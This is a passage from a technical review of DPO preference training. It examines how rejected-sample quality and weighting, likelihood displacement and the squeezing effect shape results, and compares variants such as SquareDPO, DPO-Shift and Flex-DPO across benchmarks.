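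A second experiment kept the chosen samples fixed and changed the average reward gap by replacing only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. Raising the quality of the chosen samples while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Per unit of reward, better chosen samples added 2.3 to 4.0 points, while worse rejected samples added 0.3 to 0.9.

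On UltraFeedback, three of the five benchmarks improved at every step as the rejected samples got worse, though the effect was small. Pan and colleagues' claim that performance showed no steady trend as the quality of the rejected samples changed is therefore too strong for this dataset.

They also compared online DPO with supervised training on the best responses. The table also includes their ordinary DPO run, which paired the best response with the worst. IFEval tests instruction-following, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K tests grade-school mathematics.

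| Training on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Supervised, best responses | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| Ordinary DPO, best against worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |

Supervised training produced nearly all the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 without any rejected samples. Online DPO behaved much like supervised training on every benchmark, as the theory predicts. Ordinary DPO, however, beat supervised training by 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. Duan and colleagues found a similar pattern, as supervised training lowered MMLU while the methods that used both chosen and rejected samples did not. Differences in training settings could explain some of this, but a chat benchmark alone probably understates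 what fixed rejected samples add.

### Removing each side during training

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and split the DPO gradient into its chosen and rejected terms, each with the usual factor βσ(−m), to study each without the other. At regular checkpoints they measured whether each term made the finished model's responses to a separate set of prompts more likely. This shows which term moves the model towards its final behaviour, but not whether that behaviour is good.

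Early in training, the chosen term moved the model towards its final responses and the rejected term partly offset this. From about step 3,500 the rejected term also moved the model towards those responses, and after about step 5,500 the chosen term moved it away from them. The chosen term's gradient was the longer of the two throughout, so the change wasn't due to the rejected gradient outgrowing it. Yuan and colleagues had often found the rejected gradient to be longer for individual pairs in their summarisation runs. Wang and colleagues suspect overfitting to the chosen samples, because the roles did not switch when they repeated the measurement with prompts from the training data.

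To test whether DPO needs a term that opposes the final responses, Wang and colleagues ran it without the rejected term for the first 3,000 steps. In another run, they started from the 6,000-step checkpoint and removed the chosen term. Both changes lowered the win rate against the supervised starting model. They conclude that the rejected term keeps the model from relying too heavily on the chosen samples early on, and that the chosen term later keeps the rejected term from ruining the model. In PPO, an online reinforcement learning method, they found by contrast that negative examples mainly supported exploration.

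They then tried changing the weights gradually, with a = 1 − λ and b = λ in the loss, where λ rises from 0 to 1 between two preset training steps. The rejected weight b/a starts at zero, reaches 1 halfway through the transition and grows without bound towards its end, so a single run goes from training on chosen samples alone to training on rejected samples alone. Training on chosen samples alone brought only limited improvement, and adding the rejected term brought more. Performance typically fell once the rejected term overwhelmed the chosen one. The fall was large in two of the three schedules they highlight for Pythia.

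With the best settings for each method, averaged over five runs, the win rates were:

| Model | Standard DPO | Scheduled weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 76.71% | 79.88% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.14% | 87.91% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.71% | 69.54% |

The gains are well above the variation between runs, which was at most about 0.3 points. But the schedule has two extra settings, and tuning them gives more chances to find a good run. The Qwen result is also an outlier in size. The table is weaker evidence for this particular schedule than the ablations are for the claim that both terms matter.

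### Choosing the rejected sample from many

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that generating many responses and rejecting the very worst backfires, even if worse rejected samples help a little. They drew 200 responses per prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. From each set they picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, and they trained two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on every type of pair, for a total of 84 DPO runs.

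The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The chosen sample is always the highest-scoring response.

| Rejected sample | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 16.82 | 43.11 | 15.86 | 33.49 |
| Mean − 2 SD | 19.07 | 48.12 | 19.59 | 34.23 |
| Mean − 1 SD | 18.58 | 47.79 | 17.33 | 31.69 |
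| Mean | 17.78 | 47.69 | 17.32 | 28.90 |
| Mean + 1 SD | 17.58 | 38.14 | 16.08 | 23.28 |
| Mean + 2 SD | 10.58 | 25.94 | 7.98 | 19.77 |

All four models scored higher, by 0.7 to 5.0 points, when the rejected sample was the response two standard deviations below the mean rather than the lowest-scoring one. Rejected samples that scored almost as well as the chosen one gave the worst results. The Llama instruct model's score varied by less than half a point as the rejected sample moved from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean.

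Training runs that used the lowest-scoring response as the rejected sample reached the lowest training loss, which led Xiao and colleagues to suspect overfitting. A very bad response may differ from the best one in some obvious way, so the model can separate the two without learning much about quality. When the rejected sample scored two standard deviations above the mean, the loss stalled, apparently because the model could not tell the chosen and rejected samples apart.

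One remedy is to use the highest-scoring of all the responses as the chosen sample, but the lowest-scoring of only five as the rejected sample. With 400 responses per prompt, this raised the Llama instruct model's score from 42.0 to 49.1. The lowest of five is meant to approximate the response two standard deviations below the mean, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The method probably works because rejected samples from a fairly wide range of scores are good enough.

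### Quality and weight are different things to change

The results on quality are reasonably consistent. Pan and colleagues ranked only five responses per prompt, so their worst response was usually much better than the worst of 200. The small effects they found resemble Xiao and colleagues' results for the Llama instruct model in the middle of the quality range, where performance changed little. The large drops in performance appear when the rejected sample is nearly as good as the chosen one or is the worst of a very large set.

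Wang and colleagues' ablations don't contradict this either, because they set the rejected sample's weight to zero for part of the run, whereas Pan and colleagues kept the weight at 1 and replaced one rejected sample with another. Replacing a rejected sample with a worse one doesn't change the step's effect on the chosen sample if both have the same gradient length and the same overlap with the chosen sample. Lowering the rejected weight, however, can turn a fall in the chosen sample into a rise, as in the earlier worked pair. For the same reason, Cho and colleagues can be right that rejected samples have a dominant influence on the loss even if the quality of those samples matters little.

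The source of the rejected samples may matter more than their quality. When the current model generates them, their gradients largely cancel, and the rejected weight mostly sets the strength of the KL penalty. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so there is no reason for their gradients to cancel, and the weight directly affects which responses the model learns to avoid. Pan and colleagues found that mixing in 10% on-policy data, with rejected responses from the model itself, raised AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5 to 39.4 but lowered TruthfulQA by 1.9 points. The average quality of the chosen samples stayed the same, and the change in AlpacaEval 2 was bigger than any they got by varying the quality of the rejected samples.

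The quality of the rejected sample could still change which weight works best. A rejected sample that closely resembles the chosen one tends to work only within a narrow range of weights, while a very different sample should work with a heavier weight. None of these four studies varied quality and weight together, so they cannot show whether a smaller rejected weight would improve the runs that used the worst of 200 responses. It might help if those runs overfitted to an easy contrast, but not if the worst responses carry little information about quality.

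## Where probability goes when the chosen sample loses it

When the chosen and rejected samples both become less likely, the probability they lose goes to other outputs. Razin and colleagues call the fall in the chosen sample's probability likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the chosen sample, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if those outputs are much worse.

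### Training on a single word

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to small models, conflicts between many training examples, or long responses. Razin and colleagues removed these factors by training on one prompt with one-word responses. The prompt contains a statement and asks whether the model would say it. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO at β = 0.1 and repeated this on up to ten prompts for each pair of words.

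| Model | Preference | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", other spellings of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "No" |
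| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "Sure" |

Each fall in the table is the largest between any two steps of a run, so it doesn't show how training began or ended. The step-by-step results are less alarming. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" jumped by 0.40 on average in the first five steps. But by step 25, "no" and "No" with a space in front had gained a combined 0.99. In Gemma-2B, "Yeah" was among the top gainers in only one run of ten. By step 100, in all six settings, most of the gain had gone to the chosen word or another spelling of it. So catastrophic displacement can happen even in this tiny setting, but here it was mostly brief.

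Supervised fine-tuning isn't to blame either. Without it, "Yes" gained 0.40 in seven of ten Gemma-2B runs in the first five steps.

The explanation lies in the model's last layer. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h, and every token z in the vocabulary has a vector W_z of its own. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves h in the direction W⁺ − W⁻, which changes the logit of any other token in proportion to

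⟨W_z, W⁺ − W⁻⟩

"No" and "Never" have similar meanings, and subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes what the two vectors share. What remains may have little to do with negation. In Gemma-2B, the difference had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Moving h in the direction of the difference therefore barely raises the score of "No", and it can easily raise the score of an unrelated or opposite word.

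### Predicting which pairs cause it

A longer response has a hidden vector at every token. Write H⁺ for the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and H⁻ for the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

This has the same form as the first-order condition for standard DPO, but with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Under that condition, the chosen sample's probability falls when ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ exceeds ‖g⁺‖². The full theorem multiplies each product of hidden vectors by a coefficient between −2 and 2. These coefficients turned out to be mostly positive, so the score sets them all to one and can be computed in one pass through the data, without gradients.

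To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and trained separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell in every model, and with the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict these changes: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and a comparison of only the final hidden vectors.

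CHES also depends on response length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors on UltraFeedback were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. The highest-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one. A second version of the score corrects for length by using averages instead of sums.

### A model that learns to refuse less

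The most worrying result comes from safety training, where Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them. For over 70% of prompts both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another.

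After one epoch of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The data rewarded only refusing, so helpfulness wasn't a competing goal. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the rate just as much.

The damage did not show in the loss, which ended lower than it began. But they had chosen the largest learning rate at which this was still true, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

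They then tried adding a supervised term to the loss, which prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores also prevented it, and raised the refusal rate more than the supervised term did, even though they had tuned that term's strength to give the highest refusal rate.

However, the filter kept only 5% of the training set of about 370 prompts. That is roughly 18 pairs, less than one batch of 32, so one epoch would be a single update, compared with about 12 on the full set. Less training could explain why the refusal rate didn't fall, but not why it rose. The filter probably worked because the pairs it kept tended to contain one refusal and one non-refusal, the contrast the model was supposed to learn. Keeping more than about 15% of the data made the refusal rate fall again.

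### The squeezing effect

Similarity explains which pairs lose probability better than it explains where the probability goes. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) propose that lowering the probability of an unlikely output moves probability mainly to the output that is already most likely under the model. They call this the squeezing effect.

It follows from how logits become probabilities. Suppose each output has its own freely adjustable logit. A gradient step that lowers log π(y⁻) changes the logits in proportion to

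π − e⁻

where π is the list of current probabilities and e⁻ is a list with 1 for the rejected output and 0 for the rest. Every other output's logit goes up by its own probability, so the favourite's goes up most.

Four outputs, A to D, have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. A gradient step of size one that lowers D's log-probability raises the logits of A, B and C by 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09, and lowers D's logit by 0.99. The last column shows the same step applied to A.

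| Output | Before | After a step against D | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

The step against D also lowers the probabilities of B and C, although neither was penalised. D had almost no probability to lose, so its loss accounts for less than a tenth of A's gain, and the losses from B and C account for the rest. The step against A instead lowers A's probability and raises all the others.

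Ren and Sutherland prove that the probability of the penalised output always falls and that the probability of the most likely other output always rises. The effect on the remaining outputs depends on the distribution. The squeeze is generally stronger when the distribution is more peaked and the penalised output is less likely. This is one reason to use on-policy data, since a model's own samples tend to be likely outputs, like A, while a response from another model may be as unlikely as D.

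The factor σ(−m) in DPO's gradient offers little protection, because it starts at 0.5 even when the rejected sample is already a million times less likely than the chosen one. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, likewise attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected samples whose gradient stays too large even when the pair's loss is already small.

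To look for the effect in real models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated text. Nearly all of these texts became less likely during DPO, and paraphrases of the chosen response lost probability faster than the chosen response itself.

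They then added up the log-probabilities of the model's most probable token at each position in the chosen text. Over eight epochs, this total rose from −113 to −63, whereas the log-probability of the chosen responses had risen only from −130 to −90 during supervised fine-tuning. The most probable tokens don't necessarily make up a good response, and the researchers suggest that this concentration of probability is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

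Their remedy is to make the rejected samples more likely before DPO. They fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and rejected samples, then ran ordinary DPO. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on chosen samples, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons when GPT-3.5 was the judge and 60% when Claude 3 Haiku was. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%. These models are small and old, but the experiment is a fairly direct test of the idea because it changes the starting probability of the rejected samples without changing the DPO stage.

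*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a geometric version of the explanation. Pushing down rejected samples makes the gap between the model's predictions and their targets grow quickest in the directions where the loss curves most. To counter this, the paper proposes an optimiser that favours flatter regions of the loss.

### How the rejected weight enters

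That paper treats the "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as the same thing, but they are different. Mouiche and Bahi separate three patterns: both samples losing probability, probability concentrating on outputs the model is confident in, and already unlikely outputs becoming even less likely. The difference matters when choosing a weight because the chosen sample can cancel the squeezing caused by the rejected one.

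Keep the free logits, and suppose both outputs follow exactly the same text. The chosen sample contributes a(e⁺ − π) to the step and the rejected sample contributes b(π − e⁻). Together they give

a·e⁺ − b·e⁻ + (b − a)π

The last term is the squeeze, which is zero when the weights are equal and grows as b rises above a. If b is below a, the term changes sign and pushes the favourites down. The next table uses the same four outputs, with C as the chosen sample, D as the rejected one and a = 1.

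| Rejected weight b/a | A | B | C (chosen) | D (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.00004 |

With a weight of 1 on the rejected sample, A and B both lose probability to C, the chosen sample, and A stays twice as likely as B. At a weight of 2, A starts to gain probability. At 4, C ends up less likely than before, even though the step directly pushed C up and pushed down only the rejected sample.

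Razin and colleagues use the equal-weight case to dispute Ren and Sutherland's squeezing explanation. They prove that if h is fixed and the responses are single tokens, standard DPO never lowers the probability of the chosen response. The first-order condition extends this result slightly. At b/a = 2, the change in the chosen output's log-probability is proportional to 1 − Σπ² + 2π⁻, which is always positive, so no b/a up to 2 can lower the chosen output's probability in a small step. In the example, that probability falls only when b/a exceeds about 3.6. Squeezing within a single shared context therefore can't explain why chosen samples lose probability under standard DPO.

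But two real responses share a context only until their first different token. After that, the rejected text contributes b(π − e⁻) and the chosen text contributes a(e⁺ − π), where each π is the model's next-token prediction given that text so far. The two π terms are now different distributions, so they no longer cancel. The squeeze in the rejected text therefore has strength b rather than b − a, and setting the weights equal doesn't remove it.

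Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, some of this squeeze spills over into the chosen text. Ren and Sutherland accept that the two pushes cancel when the contexts are identical, argue that squeezing dominates when they are dissimilar, and leave the cases in between to later work. Their measurements support a spill-over, since they found the rapid rise in the probability of the model's most likely tokens within the chosen text.

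So a rejected weight above 1 does two kinds of harm. It brings back the squeeze at the point where the responses split, and it strengthens the squeeze everywhere after that. A weight below 1 weakens the second kind in proportion, but only a weight of zero would eliminate it. (Razin and colleagues also prove that weighting the chosen response more heavily encourages its probability to rise.)

### Chosen samples that keep falling

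A chosen response that loses probability early in training could still regain it. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) tracked individual responses over four epochs to see whether this happened. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The table shows what share of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch also lost it in all three later ones.

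| Training run | DPO | SquareDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Reddit summaries | 99.63% | 4.21% |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 35.57% | 1.64% |

The second row shows that the first figure varies between DPO runs. In the smaller model, the probability of nearly two thirds of the responses stopped falling in at least one epoch.

Pipano and colleagues propose a different loss, SquareDPO. They start from a gap in DPO's derivation, which uses a KL penalty over every possible response. They show that a penalty over only the responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same loss. Under that weaker penalty, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every response in it, the optimal model gives each response in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. The lost probability goes to responses outside the dataset.

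The 37% comes from the function t·log t behind the KL divergence, which has its minimum at t = 1/e. SquareDPO replaces it with (log t)²/2, whose minimum is at t = 1, so the argument no longer implies a fall. They prove that having the minimum at 1 or above is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is enough. With r for a sample's probability divided by its reference probability, the loss becomes

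−log σ( β[Δ⁺/r⁺ − Δ⁻/r⁻] )

Each sample in effect has its own β, which grows as the sample becomes less likely. Pipano and colleagues argue that when a chosen sample loses probability, this larger β pulls it back towards the reference.

Another part of the explanation may be that SquareDPO stops updating the model sooner. The experiments used β = 0.01. At that value, standard DPO needs a gap of 500 between the log-ratios to reach a margin of 5. In SquareDPO, the rejected sample's term alone reaches that margin once its log-ratio has fallen by about 4.7, because dividing by a small r⁻ makes the term large. After that, the gradient is close to zero.

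The quality results fit this reading. GPT-4 compared summaries from the trained Llama model with those from the original:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquareDPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquareDPO avoided the collapse but hardly improved on the model it started from. DPO's best result, after one epoch, was only slightly better. These results are good evidence that persistent displacement can accompany serious damage, but weak evidence that preventing displacement produces a better model than a short DPO run. SquareDPO's settings were not tuned, so it may do better with tuning.

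### When displacement is harmless

Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has improved many chat models even though their chosen responses lost probability. Most requests have many acceptable answers, and the chosen response is just one of them, often written by a different model. CosyVoice's speech also improved when the chosen samples came from a stronger synthesiser, even though those samples became less likely.

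Few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so probability that leaves a correct solution will probably move to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links this to earlier findings that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning. Refusals are also at risk, even though there are many good ways to refuse, because training on two similar refusals can push the model away from what they have in common.

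In Ren and Sutherland's runs, paraphrases of the chosen response lost probability too, so the chosen response was not simply losing probability to them. If the squeezing effect moves that probability to the response that was already most likely, the outcome also depends on how good that response was. A model that already answers well may lose little besides variety, but one that tends to repeat itself could get much worse.

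A developer can't distinguish these cases from the log-probability of the chosen samples, and has to look at what the model generates. This was easy for refusals because a judge model could sort every response into one of two groups. Ordinary chat responses don't divide so cleanly, and Razin and colleagues leave open where the probability goes for them.

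## Giving the rejected sample, or parts of it, a smaller fixed weight

If lowering the likelihood of the rejected sample also lowers that of the chosen one, a simple remedy is to give the rejected sample less weight. DPO-Shift, by Yang and colleagues, does this by multiplying the rejected log-ratio by a factor f below 1, so f is the rejected weight b/a. Nothing else in the loss changes, so the method is a fairly clean test of the weight's effect.

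### One step with a smaller factor

Yang and colleagues' theorem compares one step of DPO-Shift with one step of standard DPO from the same starting point. Leaving out positive constants, DPO-Shift differs by

(1 − f)⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ in the chosen log-probability

(1 − f)( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² ) in the gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities

This is why, in the earlier worked pair, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.7 made the chosen sample rise instead of fall, but also made the gap grow more slowly. The formulas use the same factor σ(−margin) for both methods, which is exact only at the start of training, when both margins are zero.

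Razin and colleagues prove a related result for any loss that puts separate weights on the two log-probabilities. For a single pair and very small steps, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to

b( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ ) + (a − b)‖g⁺‖²

The first part is the effect of standard DPO, scaled by b. The second is positive whenever the chosen sample has the larger weight. In the example pair, where ‖g⁺‖² is 4 and the overlap is 5, weights of a = 1 and b = 0.7 give −0.7 + 1.2 = 0.5.

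The bonus doesn't guarantee a rise. At b = 0.9 the sum is −0.9 + 0.4, so the chosen sample still falls. Nor does a smaller b help when the overlap is negative, because pushing the rejected sample down then lifts the chosen one. (Razin and colleagues also show that an added supervised term gives a bonus of the same form without scaling down the first part.)

Whether a smaller factor helps therefore depends on how often the overlap is positive. Yang and colleagues measured this on the UltraFeedback test set, using Llama 3-8B after supervised fine-tuning. Lowering f favoured the chosen sample's probability in 71.4% of pairs but reduced the margin in 81.7%, which they call a fundamental trade-off.

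The two percentages can be combined. The gap can only benefit from a smaller f if the overlap exceeds ‖g⁻‖², and in that case the overlap is positive, so the chosen sample benefits too. That leaves three groups:

| Effect of a smaller f, compared with standard DPO | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Better for the chosen sample and for the gap | 18.3% |
| Better for the chosen sample, worse for the gap | 53.1% |
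| Worse for both | 28.6% |

So the trade-off applies to only about half of the pairs. For more than a quarter, a factor above 1 would be better on both counts, at least for one step. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring the overlap of every pair before training and setting f below 1 where the overlap is positive and above 1 where it is negative, but they leave this to future work.

Their averages also imply that the mean overlap between the chosen and rejected gradients was about a fifth of the mean squared length of the rejected gradient. If the two gradients were equally long, their cosine similarity would be roughly 0.2, far below the 0.8 to 0.9 that Yuan and colleagues measured between summaries. The comparison is rough, because a few pairs with very long gradients could dominate these averages, but it is a reason to doubt that one factor would suit both datasets.

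### What the sweeps found

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback and, separately, on Capybara, another preference dataset. They tried fixed values of f from 0.5 to 0.99, and schedules that raised or lowered f linearly between 1 and a lower value (0.75, 0.85 or 0.95).

The results matched the theorem. As f decreased, the chosen responses became more likely, but reward accuracy (the share of test pairs with a positive margin) fell. With f at 0.9 or 0.95, reward accuracy was almost the same as under standard DPO, and the chosen responses were clearly more likely. Even f = 0.99 visibly shifted the chosen probabilities.

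Reducing the factor by only 5% had a surprisingly large effect. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 19.0 on the chosen test responses after standard DPO and 4.5 with f = 0.95. On average, each chosen token was therefore about four times as likely with the smaller factor.

Splitting the update into two parts suggests why:

a·g⁺ − b·g⁻ = ½(a + b)(g⁺ − g⁻) + ½(a − b)(g⁺ + g⁻)

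The first part separates the two samples. The second moves the model towards both if a is larger than b, and away from both if b is larger. Standard DPO lacks the second part. At f = 0.95, the second part's coefficient is 0.025, against 0.975 for the first. But the second part probably adds up over thousands of pairs, because most responses have fluent, ordinary text in common. Much of the first part probably cancels, because the difference between a good response and a bad one varies from prompt to prompt.

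In one of Yang and colleagues' examples from UltraFeedback, the chosen and rejected responses are both the single word "Female." The model learns nothing from such a pair under standard DPO. With f below 1, the pair acts as a weak supervised example that makes the answer more likely. With f above 1, it makes the answer less likely, and the push hardly weakens as the probability falls. At β = 0.1 and f = 1.05, the log-ratio would have to fall by 400 before the margin reached 2.

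Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 with Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, and the model soon produced unreadable text. They advise against going above 1 unless the overlap is negative for the overwhelming majority of pairs. Their advice fits the argument above, but it is based on one model and one dataset. A perplexity of 19 also suggests that standard DPO had already pushed this model far from the chosen responses, so a factor slightly above 1 might work in a gentler run.

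A higher probability for the chosen responses doesn't by itself mean better answers. Yang and colleagues measured quality with MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4o scored the replies out of 10. The table shows some of the UltraFeedback runs.

| Rejected factor f | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.6 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
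| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.85 | 6.64 | 6.78 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (standard DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| Falling from 1 to 0.75 | 6.61 | 6.74 |
| Rising from 0.75 to 1 | 6.59 | 6.78 |
| Falling from 1 to 0.95 | 6.61 | 6.94 |
| Rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Small factors clearly hurt. At f = 0.5, Llama improved 55% as much as it did with standard DPO, and Qwen improved 27% as much. The evidence that a factor just below 1 helps is much weaker. Three of the ten fixed factors from 0.5 to 0.95 beat standard DPO on Llama, and none did on Qwen. On Llama, raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered the score by 0.29 points, which is more than the best factor's gain of 0.23 over standard DPO, so differences of this size are probably noise.

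Yang and colleagues found that lowering the factor f from 1 to 0.75 during training gave a better balance between chosen probability and reward accuracy than a constant 0.75. This may be weak evidence about the effect of schedules, because the factor averaged 0.875 during that run. That run's MT-Bench scores were close to those of a constant 0.85.

Yang and colleagues also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare answers from DPO-Shift and standard DPO. DPO-Shift consistently won when f was fairly close to 1. However, they gave the Llama model a reference answer from the dataset and asked which answer was closer to it in meaning, as well as which was better. A smaller rejected weight pulls the trained model towards the dataset's chosen answers, so the design of this test favours DPO-Shift. The perplexity result has the same problem. They also noticed that models trained with standard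 DPO tended to write longer and less meaningful answers, which is a more direct sign of a difference in quality.

### The cost in theory

A loss with unequal weights on the chosen and rejected samples does not follow from DPO's derivation, because the log Z(x) term cancels only when the two weights are equal. *GAW-PO*, which weights individual rejected tokens, acknowledges that it also departs from the derivation and describes its loss as a "contrastive surrogate" for DPO's objective.

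Suppose two responses have rewards of 3 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference of 1 matters, so rewards of 13 and 12 give the same predicted preference. If the rejected reward has a weight of 0.5, the weighted difference is 3 − 1 = 2 for the first pair and 13 − 6 = 7 for the second. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the better response is then 88% for the first pair and 99.9% for the second, even though the rewards in each pair still differ by 1.

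Pairs on which judges are evenly split show what this means for training. Half the time response A is the chosen sample, and half the time it is response B. At the start of standard DPO, the two orderings cancel and the model learns nothing, as it should. With a weight of f on whichever response was rejected, the average update is proportional to

(1 − f)( g_A + g_B )

The model therefore learns to make both responses more likely just because they are in the dataset. If f were above 1, it would learn to make both less likely.

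A weight below 1 thus mixes some imitation into preference learning. This could well help if the dataset's responses are good, but it would do harm if both responses in many pairs were poor. The developer also loses the guarantee that the model that minimises the loss has the highest reward after the KL penalty. That guarantee was already limited in practice, since standard DPO can reach a low loss while the chosen sample's probability collapses. The objection is therefore a good reason to tune f, but not to keep it at 1.

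### Separate settings for the two sides

*3D-Properties* gives each sample its own β, in a variant called Flex-DPO:

−log σ( β⁺Δ⁺ − β⁻Δ⁻ )

This loss belongs to the same family, with a rejected weight of β⁻/β⁺. The paper justifies a smaller β⁻ by the large derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected sample's probability. As explained earlier, the factor that makes this derivative large cancels when training adjusts parameters. But when the chosen and rejected samples overlap, lowering the rejected sample's probability also lowers the chosen sample's, and a smaller β⁻ still reduces that effect.

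Its main test was writing Chinese poems, which can be scored automatically because they follow rules on line count, line length, rhyme and tone. With β⁺ fixed at 0.1, scores improved as β⁻ fell to about 0.08, then got worse as it fell further. A β⁻ of 0.08 gives a rejected weight of 0.8, at the lower end of what worked for DPO-Shift. The paper suggests that if β⁻ is too small, the loss behaves like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen samples and the model generalises less well.

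For mathematics, the same settings of 0.1 and 0.08 produced these shares of fully correct solutions, as graded by GPT-4:

| Baichuan2-33B | MATH problems | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Standard DPO | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Flex-DPO | 30.1% | 81.2% |

The gains over standard DPO are about 4 problems out of 2,000 and 11 out of 1,072, which could easily be due to chance. *3D-Properties* also reports that β⁻ = 0.01, a weight of only 0.1 on the rejected sample, still beat standard DPO on mathematics. The best weight therefore seems to depend on the task, or the weight may hardly matter on some tasks.

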